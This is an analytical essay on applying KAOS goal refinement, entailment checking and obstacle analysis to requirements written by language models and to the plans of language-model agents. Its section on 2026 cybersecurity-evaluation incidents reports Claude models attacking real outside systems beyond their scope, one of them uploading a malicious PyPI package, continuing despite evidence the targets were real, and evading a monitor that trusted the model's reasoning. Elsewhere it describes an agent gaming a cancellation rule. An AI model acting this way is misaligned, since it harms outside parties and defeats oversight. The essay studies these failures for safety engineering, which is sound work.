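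A second system from the same group, *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), records why each requirement survived the debate. It treats every proposal, criticism and revision as an argument that may attack others. An argument is accepted if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. Three raters scored the justification of 21 requirements at 4.32 out of 5, against 3.07 for a version without this method. However, they saw the argument graph for *ArgRE* and only a list of requirements for the other version. Coverage of standards fell to 84.7%, and only 40.9% of the accepted requirements had a complete trace.

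These rules give an odd result in the sensor example. The final design defeats the earlier revision that had replaced the 500-millisecond proposal, and the criticism of that proposal has also been defeated. The original proposal therefore counts as accepted again, alongside the final design, until a later step merges them. Although the rules are formal, they determine which statements are accepted in a debate regardless of what those statements entail.

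### Structural checks and logical checks

Both systems call their fourth step "verification". In ArgRE, it consists of these checks:

| Check | Method |
|---|---|
| Every goal has a description, a level and the other required fields | Fixed rules |
| The graph has no cycles | Fixed rules |
| Every goal above the lowest level has at least one child | Fixed rules |
| Every goal connects to a top-level goal | Fixed rules |
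| References to the debate record are valid | Fixed rules |
| Some passage in the standards resembles the goal | Text similarity |
| Some requirement satisfies each applicable clause | Judgement by a language model |

QUARE's checks are similar. Both papers also report a "logical consistency" score, based on a search for contradictory numbers or yes-or-no statements. Every system they score this way gets a perfect 1.000, so the score cannot distinguish between them.

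None of these checks tests whether subgoals entail their parent. If someone deletes the speed sensor's expectation from the train-door refinement, the graph still has no cycles, the door goal still has children, and every remaining goal has a parent. The graph therefore passes the structural checks, but a solver would return a countermodel in which the sensor is stuck.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot determine whether a safety goal is sufficient or whether someone has overlooked a hazard. They consider this a limit of any automated method. I think they are right about overlooked hazards but too pessimistic about sufficiency. If the goals are written as formulas, a solver can check whether they are sufficient given the stated domain properties. They give KAOS's temporal logic as a reason for choosing KAOS, but none of the checks they list uses it.

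### From English to temporal logic

A logical check needs formulas, and language models have become fairly good at writing them. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* tested six models on 15 requirements from real specification documents, with five attempts each. First-attempt accuracy was 83% for GPT 5.2, 81% for Gemini 3 Pro and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since appeared and may do better.

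The length of a requirement was a poor guide to its difficulty. All 30 attempts were correct for a requirement to retry a failed connection until one of several things happens. Only 5 of 30 were correct for a short requirement that permits manual override except under two special conditions. A typical wrong formula permitted override when neither condition holds but did not prohibit it when one does.

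Translating a whole goal model is harder than translating separate sentences, because the formulas must share a vocabulary. If one subgoal mentions `DoorsClosed` and another `DoorsShut`, a solver treats them as unrelated facts and the proof fails. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o had to use a given set of names, and only 8.3% of its formulas were correct. With five examples in the prompt, 14.7% were correct. It often used the wrong names or invented new ones. GPT-4o is an old model, but an analyst can reduce the problem for any model by choosing and defining the names before translation.

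Sometimes an English sentence has no single correct translation. Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean that the grant comes in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, detect such ambiguity by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement five times. A solver then looks for a state that one translation allows and another forbids. For a permitted temperature range of 33 to 40 °C, the solver returned exactly 33 °C, because only some translations included the limits. The method flagged 12 of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. After the model reworded them, all 12 produced consistent translations, but someone who knows the machine still has to confirm that the new wording is right.

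### Who should do what

Solvers can make up for some of the models' weaknesses in logic. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) describes SAT-LLM, which combines a language model with a solver. SAT-LLM found about four fifths of the conflicts in a set of requirements, with no false alarms, and did better than ChatGPT alone.

Hall and Eiers also had Claude answer 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation. The solver confirmed 55.4% of the answers at first, 80.0% when Claude got a list of the violated requirements as feedback, and 98.5% when it also got a concrete counterexample. The solver confirms an answer if it follows from the formulas, so the answer can still be wrong if a formula is wrong.

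Analysts also need to interpret the solver's reports. The solver found that a rule for when the patient's venous pressure falls below a limit was redundant, because another requirement keeps the pressure well above that limit. In KAOS terms, low pressure is an obstacle to that requirement, and the rule is a countermeasure. An analyst who deleted the rule would remove the patient's protection if the machine failed to maintain the pressure. Hall and Eiers rightly treat redundancy as a reason for review.

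These results suggest the following division of labour:

| | Task |
|---|---|
| Language model | Propose subgoals, formulas, domain properties and obstacles |
| Solver | Check entailment, consistency and minimality, and return countermodels |
| Person | Check that the formulas mean what people intended and that the domain properties are true |

The person's task is especially important when the model repairs a refinement that has failed a check. The model could pass the check by weakening the parent goal or adding a convenient domain property instead of supplying the missing subgoal. The parent goal and Dom should therefore stay fixed during repairs unless a person approves the change.

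The same division would suit obstacle analysis. A language model could quickly suggest many of the necessary conditions that regression needs, and a solver could check the resulting obstacles. This is still a proposal. Sharfuddin and Breaux leave obstacles to future work. QUARE's safety role has to identify hazards, but its pipeline has no step that searches for obstacles to each leaf goal. REAL adds obstacles to a goal model, but it gets them from failures in a simulator.

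### A wrong formula that passes every check

Suppose the railway wants the manual door release to be enabled except while the train is moving. A language model makes the same mistake as with the manual override and proposes this refinement:

```
Parent        ¬Moving ⇒ ReleaseEnabled
Expectation   ¬Moving ⇒ measuredSpeed = 0           (speed sensor)
Requirement   measuredSpeed = 0 ⇒ ReleaseEnabled    (train controller)
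```

The subgoals entail the parent, because a stationary train has a measured speed of zero and the controller then enables the release. They are consistent, since a train that stands still forever with its release enabled satisfies both. They are also minimal, because without the expectation the sensor could report 40 on a stationary train, and without the requirement the controller could leave the release disabled.

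Now consider a train that is moving at 40 km/h with a measured speed of 40 and its release enabled. It satisfies all three formulas, because none of them restricts the release on a moving train with a correct reading. But this is exactly what the railway wanted to prevent. The parent goal should also have included:

Moving ⇒ ¬ReleaseEnabled

With this addition, the solver would return the moving train as a countermodel. The analyst would then have to add that the measured speed is nonzero while the train is moving, and that the controller disables the release whenever the measured speed is nonzero.

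The solver can expose a mistranslation that contradicts another requirement. In one test by Andresel and colleagues, a model translated "no request shall be granted" as "no request is ever made", and the solver found that this contradicted the requirement that some request will be made. The door release has no other requirement for a mistranslation to contradict.

Translating the formula back into English is another possible safeguard. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) does this automatically and withholds a translation if a model judges that the two versions differ too much. Here the result would be "whenever the train is not moving, the release is enabled". This is true of the intended system, so a reader could easily accept it without noticing the missing half. Comparing several translations helps only if they differ, and four of the six models got the override requirement wrong in all five attempts.

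A concrete case is easier to judge than a formula. The analyst can have the solver look for a state that the formulas allow in which the train is moving and the release is enabled. The analyst can then show any such state to someone who runs trains, who can see that it is wrong without knowing temporal logic.

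## How would checked refinement work for a task given to a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools, for example to copy files or change a database setting. Someone gives it a task in a sentence or two of English, and it breaks the task into steps. Such a plan is a refinement, so the usual tests apply to it. The steps should entail the task, and each step needs an agent that can realize it. The KAOS concepts carry over as follows:

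| KAOS concept | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Agent | The language-model agent, a tool, another program or a person |
| Requirement | A subgoal for which the language-model agent is responsible |
| Expectation | A subgoal for which a tool, another program or a person is responsible |
| Monitored variables | What the prompt and the results of tool calls contain |
| Controlled variables | Whatever its tools and credentials allow it to change |
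| Required precondition | A check that must succeed before a tool call goes ahead |
| Required trigger condition | A situation in which a tool call has to happen |
| Obstacle | A condition that defeats a subgoal, including a mistake by the language-model agent |

### A plan that meets its deadlines and loses records

In this invented example, a shop owner tells a language-model agent to move the customer database to a new server within 8 hours without losing any data. A web shop, a billing program and the support staff all use the database. *Start* means that the owner gives the go-ahead, *OnNew* means that all three use the database on the new server, and *AllCopied* means that the new server holds the latest version of every saved record.

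The language-model agent proposes to copy the records within 5 hours and then switch everyone over within 2:

```
Parent   Start ⇒ ◊≤8h (OnNew ∧ AllCopied)

Copy     Start ⇒ ◊≤5h AllCopied
Switch   AllCopied ⇒ ◊≤2h OnNew
```

The deadlines add up to 7 hours, so a reviewer who checks only the timing would approve the plan. But it does not entail the parent goal, as this behaviour shows:

| Hour | Records saved | Records on the new server | Server in use |
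|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | Old |
| 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Old |
| 6 | 10,001 | 10,000 | Old |
| 7 and after | 10,001 | 10,000 | New |

The copy is complete at hour 5 and the switch follows 2 hours later, so both steps succeed. A customer who registered at hour 6 is missing from the new server for good. The plan lacks a persistence condition, which is a Maintain goal:

```
Keep     AllCopied ⇒ AllCopied W (OnNew ∧ AllCopied)
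```

Adding this goal completes the proof. *Copy* makes *AllCopied* true within 5 hours, and *Switch* puts everyone on the new server at most 2 hours after that. *Keep* ensures that *AllCopied* stays true until both conditions hold, which happens no later than hour 7. The refinement is also minimal. The table is a countermodel for the plan without *Keep*. Without *Copy*, the plan may never copy anything, and without *Switch*, it may leave everyone on the old server.

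### Who can keep the copy complete?

The language-model agent can run the copying tool and change the setting that determines which server everyone uses, but it can't stop the web shop from saving a new customer on the old server. *Keep* therefore depends on variables that the agent doesn't control, so the agent can't realize this goal alone.

One solution is to make the database staff responsible for blocking changes to the old server:

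```
Expectation   AllCopied ⇒ ReadOnly W OnNew             (database staff)
Dom           AllCopied ∧ ReadOnly ⇒ ○AllCopied
```

If nobody can change the old server, a complete copy stays complete from one tick to the next until the switch, so *Keep* follows. The staff cannot react at the same tick the copy is complete, so they have to block changes a little earlier. The domain property also needs checking, because on some systems an administrator's program may be able to write to a database even when it is read-only for everyone else. Letier and van Lamsweerde also call such an expectation on the environment a "normative policy", a term that suits a rule people have to follow.

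The other solution is for the language-model agent to ask the owner for permission to make the old server read-only. The expectation then becomes a requirement. KAOS lets only one agent control a variable, so the owner has to decide who controls this setting. If the language-model agent has administrator credentials, it may be able to change the setting without asking, in which case the agent model no longer describes the real system.

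### From a leaf goal to a tool call

The language-model agent can't observe *AllCopied* directly. Suppose a comparison tool confirms a complete copy within 30 minutes, which leaves 90 minutes for the switch. The agent's leaf goal is then to switch only after a successful comparison, and within 90 minutes of it.

The "only" is necessary because the parent formula allows the switch to happen before copying is finished. A language-model agent could switch everyone to an empty server at hour 1 and finish copying at hour 5. *OnNew* and *AllCopied* would then both be true at hour 5, but the shop would have been without most of its customer records for four hours.

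If a tick lasts one minute, the Bounded Achieve pattern supplies the trigger, and "only" becomes a permission:

```
Tool call switch_server
  DomPre    The old server is in use
  DomPost   The new server is in use
  ReqPre    The latest comparison found no differences, and the old
            server has been read-only since that comparison began
  ReqTrig   A comparison succeeded 89 minutes ago, and the old
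            server has been in use ever since
```

The program that carries out the tool calls can enforce the permission by refusing a call that comes too early. It can't enforce the trigger this way, because an agent that has stopped working makes no call to refuse. Enforcing the trigger requires a timer that makes the call or alerts a person.

The two conditions also break the KAOS consistency rule. If someone lifts the read-only setting 40 minutes after the comparison, then at minute 89 the language-model agent is required to switch but not permitted to. The owner has to resolve this by deciding which goal takes priority. If losing nothing matters more than meeting the deadline, the trigger should apply only while the permission holds, and otherwise the agent should report the problem.

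### Three obstacles

Regression through what the database staff know about the servers yields obstacles to the leaf goals. For the read-only expectation, suppose that a restart cancels the setting:

```
Expectation   AllCopied ⇒ ReadOnly W OnNew
Negation      ◊(AllCopied ∧ (¬OnNew U (¬ReadOnly ∧ ¬OnNew)))
Dom           ReadOnly ⇒ ¬Restarting
Obstacle      ◊(AllCopied ∧ (¬OnNew U (Restarting ∧ ¬OnNew)))
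```

In words, the old server restarts after the copy is complete but before the switch. The same procedure gives an obstacle to the copying step and one to the accuracy of the comparison:

| Leaf goal | Necessary condition | Obstacle | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old server stays read-only | It does not restart | It restarts before the switch | Store the setting so that it survives a restart |
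| The copy takes at most 5 hours | The connection averages at least 100 MB per second | The connection is slower | Measure the speed for ten minutes, and ask the owner for a later deadline if it is too low |
| A successful comparison means a complete copy | Every record has the same contents on both servers | The tool only counts records and misses a changed address | Use a tool that compares contents |

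The speed limit assumes a database of 1.8 terabytes. At 80 MB per second, copying would take 6 hours and 15 minutes, and the whole move could take 15 minutes too long.

The last resolution also affects the timing. If comparing contents takes an hour instead of 30 minutes, the switch could come as late as 7 hours and 30 minutes after the start. The parent goal still follows, but with 30 minutes to spare instead of an hour.

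### The 2026 incidents as a failed expectation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which a plan relied on an expectation that nobody had checked. In each, one of Anthropic's Claude models had to break into a machine in a test environment and retrieve secret information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left access open, and the models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations.

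In KAOS terms, the safety of the test rested on an argument like this one, for every system s:

```
Parent        Attacked(s) ⇒ InExercise(s)
Expectation   Reachable(s) ⇒ InExercise(s)      (test environment)
Dom           Attacked(s) ⇒ Reachable(s)
```

The entailment is valid, but the argument includes no requirement on the model. None of the four prompts named the systems in scope. When isolation failed, no other subgoal protected outside systems. The minimality check would have marked a rule about scope as superfluous, since isolation was enough for the entailment. Obstacle analysis would give a reason to keep the rule, as a countermeasure in case isolation fails.

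Responsibility for the expectation was also unclear. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the partner that built the tests. Neither knew the connection was open. The post says that testing every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs in real time could have exposed the problem sooner.

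Van Lamsweerde distinguishes belief from knowledge in his work on security goals. An agent believes P if P is among the properties stored in its memory, and it knows P only if P is also true. By this definition, the models believed the prompt's false statement that they had no internet access, but did not know it. The definition doesn't cover how an agent uses what is in its memory, which turned out to matter a great deal.

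In two of the incidents, the goal also became impossible. One model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but another misconfiguration prevented it. It tried to abort seven more times during the run. When a goal can become impossible, one KAOS tactic is to add an exception for those cases. Anthropic tested something similar by replaying the run with the 24-hour machine. When the instructions allowed the model to end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay.

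### What the failed expectation leaves unexplained

If the false statement about isolation fully explained the models' behavior, evidence that it was false should have stopped them. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It no longer held this view by September, after it had replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Separate copies of the model, shown each tool result from the run in isolation, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. At one point in the replays, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model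 noted this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, a case of the "confused with another object" prompt from obstacle analysis. It recognised that the company was real but took it to be part of the exercise. The researchers varied what it saw:

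| Change to the replay | Replays in which it accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A direct message forbidding access | 0% |

For this model, the missing rule about scope seems to explain more than the false statement about isolation. Neither is enough to explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: reasoning biased towards whatever justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no single root cause, though it believes that leaving some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training contributed.

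These are a company's findings about its own models, and language models graded many of the replays. But a separate incident supports them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a failure of isolation cannot explain that case.

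### Three objections from 4D-ARE

In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) propose a method for specifying language-model agents that support business decisions. They argue that goal-oriented methods such as KAOS contain the right ideas but need adapting, for three reasons.

One difficulty is that these methods assume consistent behaviour, whereas language-model agents are probabilistic. KAOS lets an agent do anything its conditions permit, because the proof covers every permitted behaviour, but it assumes that the agent meets its requirements every time. Cailliau's satisfaction rates relax this assumption, but they need a worst-case figure, which for a language-model agent can depend on small details. When Anthropic researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 40% if the reminder came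 three turns earlier. The worst-case rate is therefore at most 40%, which is far too low for a safety goal. A better answer from KAOS is agent substitution, in which ordinary software checks the permission and refuses any call that lacks it.

Yu and Zhao next object that KAOS treats obstacles as exceptions, while language-model agents need prohibitions as primary constraints. They therefore turn obstacles into a list of things the agent must not do. But KAOS already expresses prohibitions through Avoid goals and required preconditions, and van Lamsweerde notes that analysts of security-critical systems use Avoid goals frequently. Obstacles describe conditions that can defeat a goal, including some that no prohibition on the agent can prevent, such as a connection too slow for the database move.

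But the objection is right that, under KAOS's pruning semantics, an agent may do anything that no condition forbids. Nobody can list every harmful action in advance, so a precondition that permits only named systems is safer than a list of forbidden ones.

The last objection is that goal-oriented methods produce specifications for code, whereas people configure language-model agents with prompts. This difference matters little for tool calls, because the software around the language model can enforce a permission as well as a conventional program can. It matters more for the text an agent writes. Yu and Zhao developed their method on an assistant for bank managers that must never make recommendations about anyone's employment, promotion or pay. Such advice can appear in any sentence, so blocking a particular tool call would not prevent it. The rule goes into a prompt of about 200 lines, and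 KAOS cannot prove that a language model will follow it.

Their method doesn't solve this either. They tried it in one pilot at a bank, illustrated it with constructed examples, and described their observations as hypotheses.

### What entailment cannot show

Checking the steps of a refinement cannot reveal that the goal being refined is the wrong one. An earlier version of the bank assistant retrieved the right figures and reasoned correctly, but when a manager asked why a completion rate was only 80%, it replied with more figures instead of the cause she wanted. Checking its steps would not have exposed the problem, because every step served the mistaken goal of answering the literal question.

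The database plan has the same weakness. It can keep the old server read-only for a couple of hours, during which the shop can't register customers. The parent goal doesn't rule this out, so the proof is valid even if the owner minds. If the owner does mind, the refinement needs another goal and a different plan, perhaps one that copies each new record to both servers as it arrives. A solver won't find the missing goal, but asking WHY the owner wants the move may reveal it.

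Entailment also can't show that the language-model agent will pursue its leaf goal, because the argument assumes that the agent will meet that requirement. The same refinement would have passed the same checks for three models that behaved differently in simulated versions of the hacking exercise. Anthropic found at least one severely harmful action in 12% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 31% with Claude Opus 5 and 82% with Mythos 5. The program running the simulations was meant to provoke such actions, so these rates don't predict ordinary use.

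Analysts can rely less on this premise by borrowing from van Lamsweerde's threat analysis. The analyst imagines an attacker who knows the whole model, then works backwards from a harmful outcome to conditions that the attacker can observe or control. The language-model agent can take the attacker's place without anyone assuming that it is malicious. For the database, one harmful outcome is that the old records disappear before anyone has confirmed the copy. If the agent's credentials allow it to delete them, one mistaken command could cause this. Van Lamsweerde's tactic of putting the harmful action beyond the attacker's control would mean giving the agent credentials that can read the old database but not delete it.

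A monitor that watches the language-model agent is another safeguard, but it is also an agent with its own obstacles. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed. An analyst who had treated the model's error and the monitor's error as independent would have badly underestimated the risk.

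## Do language-model agents do better when their plans are checked?

A solver would have rejected the first plan for moving the shop's database, but that example doesn't show how often real plans have such gaps or whether catching them improves results. Several experiments since 2025 have checked language models' plans. The mathematics experiments come closest to the KAOS test. Many others check plans against fixed rules, which doesn't show whether the steps are enough to achieve the user's goal.

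### Checking that the steps suffice

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove competition problems in Lean. If a direct attempt fails, the model proposes lemmas and writes a proof of the theorem that assumes they are true. LEAP keeps the decomposition only if Lean accepts this proof, so the lemmas must entail the theorem. The decompositions form an AND/OR graph much like the one in KAOS. *Hilbert* (2025), *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) and *ProsaBuddy* (2026) use similar checks.

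Kung and colleagues report these solve rates on 30 basic and 30 advanced problems:

| Method, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 128 separate attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One attempt, revised up to 20 times using Lean's feedback | 36.6% | not reported |
| Numina, a coding agent without LEAP's graph | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| LEAP without sharing lemmas between branches | 73.3% | 40.0% |
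| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

The gains are large, but LEAP differs from the other methods in several ways at once, and no row removes only the entailment check.

Kung and colleagues did remove a different part, a model that reviews whether the proposed lemmas make the problem easier. On one of the hardest problems, LEAP needed two runs to succeed with the reviewer and failed in all eight runs without it. In one failed run, the model reduced a theorem to a lemma, then reduced that lemma to a copy of the original theorem. Since any goal entails itself, such a refinement can pass all three KAOS conditions without making progress. A KAOS analyst would notice that no agent can realize the goal yet.

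Mathematics is also a forgiving setting for this test. Lean checks the finished proof anyway, so an early check saves effort but doesn't prevent harm. Nothing outside the proof can change while the model works on it.

*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) applies a similar test to plans of action, such as delivering a package by truck and plane. Its planner has a library of ways to divide tasks. When none fits, the planner prompts GPT-4 Turbo for a sequence of actions, simulates them, and checks whether they achieve the parent task. This amounts to checking entailment from one known starting state, with the action descriptions serving as Dom.

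In three toy domains, the planner solved every listed solvable problem within five attempts. It also rejected GPT-4 Turbo's proposals for three problems that had no solution. But the study has no comparison without the check, so it is better evidence that accepted plans are correct than that checking improves performance. The simulation also allows only the planner's own actions to change the world, so it would miss the customer who registers while the database is being moved.

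In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of checking a plan. In the formal check, GPT-5 translated the plan and its goal into logic, and a model checker determined whether the plan reached the goal. In the simpler check, GPT-5 judged the plan directly.

Direct judgement was correct for 99.6% of the plans. The formal check was correct for 95.9% of the plans it could settle, and errors in the translations left another 6.9% unsettled. It also rejected about 7% of the valid plans it settled and took three times as long. For plans like these, direct judgement seems the better choice.

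### Checking that a plan follows the rules

In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on customer service and computer tasks. They used a language model to help translate each domain's policies into formulas about tool calls. For example, one formula allows an agent to cancel an airline booking only after a check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of it.

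Before execution, a verifier checks that the plan meets each tool's preconditions, can't get stuck and follows the policies on every path. During execution, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule.

With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of 50 airline tasks and 90.4% of 114 retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56% and 46.5% for the best alternatives. Soteria had no violations with any of the four models tested, as expected, since its monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation. He et al. also corrected and added formulas while auditing the results.

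With Opus, the checks raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80. On the computer tasks, Soteria was cheaper but completed only 18.6% of them. Opus without safeguards completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without a violation.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Success here means completing the task without a violation:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
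|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + Verification before execution | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| + Reusable sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| + Monitor during execution | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

With verification, GPT-5.4-mini gained one task out of 50 and Gemini gained none. With the monitor, GPT-5.4-mini gained 5 and Gemini gained 12. Gemini completed 62% of the tasks both with and without the monitor, so its gain came entirely from avoiding violations.

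*AgentSpec* (2025) is a simpler system that applies rules during execution without a verified plan. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria had none. So most of the measured benefit seems to come from enforcing required preconditions, in the KAOS sense.

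Soteria's three checks don't establish that a plan fulfils the user's request. A plan that looks up a booking and then always refuses to cancel it could pass all of them.

An experiment in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gap matters. The system tested extends CaMeL, which defends language-model agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Before any tool runs, a model checker tests the agent's plan against security rules, such as that a new password must come from a trusted source.

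With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner, both systems permitted plans for 22 of 97 tasks that failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. They blocked another 17 tasks. CaMeLoT can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops and treats uncertain data as untrusted.

CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the user's prompt, for example that every execution eventually calls the tool that isolates an infected computer. This brings it closer to KAOS, but the call is only one step needed to isolate the computer. If the tool fails, the computer stays connected even though the plan has met the requirement.

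Contracts for language-model agents could eventually support a fuller test. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) separates what an agent must guarantee from what it may assume about its environment, much as KAOS separates requirements from expectations. A monitor can then distinguish a broken guarantee from a failed assumption. Xiao and colleagues call this a first step toward composing and refining contracts.

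Scale is another obstacle. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that model-checked plans for realistic long tasks, which can involve hundreds of actions.

### How often is the decomposition at fault?

The best-known study of failures in groups of language-model agents is by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their taxonomy sorts 1,642 run records into 14 kinds of failure, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

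*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not fix all these failures. Better specifications may not be enough either, since clearer roles and better coordination were insufficient in an early version of the study, described in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

Even failures of planning are not all failures of entailment. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) identifies three common ones:

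| Planning failure | Would an entailment check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The steps are logically wrong or unsuitable for the task | Yes, if they don't entail the goal |
| The steps are plausible but beyond the abilities of whoever must carry them out | No, this is a failure of realizability |
| The model repeats the same failed step | No, the step may be necessary |

Execution can be a larger problem than planning. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), language-model agents followed plans written by people and still succeeded in only 36.4% of tasks. Better plans alone would therefore have left most of those tasks unfinished.

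Language-model agents also ignore evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on it. *PIVOT* (2026) also found that agents failed more often because they ignored information than because they lacked it.

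None of these studies measures how many failures an entailment check would have prevented. The closest figure is the 22 failed plans in CaMeLoT, but some of those plans may have been based on a misunderstood goal, which the check might not reveal.

### Critics, tests and replanning

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) compared several cheaper methods. In its system, VeriMAP, GPT-4.1 divides a task into subtasks and writes tests for each, and the weaker GPT-4o mini carries out the subtasks. If a subtask keeps failing its tests, GPT-4.1 makes a new plan.

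| Method | Hard programming tasks | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 36.5% | 40.8% |
| Plan without checks | 28.4% | 21.4% |
| Plan with a model as critic, and replanning | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| Plan with the planner's tests, no replanning | 31.1% | 32.0% |
| Plan with the planner's tests, and replanning | 40.5% | 41.2% |

Specific tests worked better than a general critic here, and replanning added about nine percentage points. The additional cost was about a tenth of a cent per task. But on the mathematics problems, the whole system barely did better than GPT-4.1 alone.

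The tests could also do worse than a critic. When Claude Sonnet 4 made the plans for a question-answering benchmark, the version with tests scored 64.6%, the version with a critic scored 79.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone scored 84.4%. VeriMAP also doesn't check whether passing every subtask's tests is enough to complete the whole task, so it shares the gap that KAOS refinement is meant to close.

These results suggest when each cheaper method should be enough.

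Testing the final result is enough if the test covers everything that matters and someone can undo a failure. He et al. describe an airline task in which GPT-5.4-mini, running without safeguards, upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. It then cancelled that booking and another without checking whether the passenger had already flown. The benchmark gave full credit because the final database was as expected.

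A critic should be enough for short plans whose relevant facts are all in the text, as in the experiment by Ramani and colleagues. A critic that shares the planner's mistakes is less reliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify that plan when reviewing its own work.

Replanning helps when the failure is visible and the language-model agent can still recover. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response repaired the damage. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) also found that agents often left a valid path and failed to return to it, even after finding useful tools.

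Rules on tool calls are enough if the danger comes from particular calls and the record contains the information needed to check them against the rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the quality of this record matters as much as the language of the rules.

Checking entailment makes more sense for the database move, because a lost record may be impossible to recover by the time anyone notices. Even then, the check is worth doing only if someone can accurately state the goal and the relevant domain properties.

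### An experiment on entailment itself

To isolate the value of the check, researchers could give the same language-model agent the same tasks, tools, runtime rules and planning budget, and vary only the feedback on its plans:

| Condition | Feedback before execution |
|---|---|
| Blind revision | A request to improve the plan, with no reason |
| Rules | A solver reports broken rules and preconditions |
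| Critic | A second model judges whether the steps suffice |
| Entailment | A solver reports broken rules and gives a countermodel if the steps don't suffice |

Blind revision controls for the benefit of another attempt. People should write the goals and domain properties beforehand, and the planner and critic should receive them in every condition. Otherwise the entailment condition might do better only because it had a more careful description of the task.

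In some tasks, other people or programs should change the environment during the run, so that a missing persistence condition affects the outcome. A few tasks should contain a false domain property, to measure how often a valid proof leads to a bad plan.

The researchers should judge success by the final state and the events that led to it, without using the solver's verdict. They should also count harmful actions and rejected plans that would have worked, and measure the time and money spent.

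Fifty tasks would be too few, because each one changes the success rate by two percentage points. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% with 80% power takes about 350 tasks per condition if the conditions use different tasks, and usually fewer if they use the same ones.

An easier first experiment would use LEAP. Kung and colleagues removed its reviewer and kept Lean's check on each decomposition. Keeping the reviewer and having Lean check only the finished proof would measure how much time the early entailment check saves.
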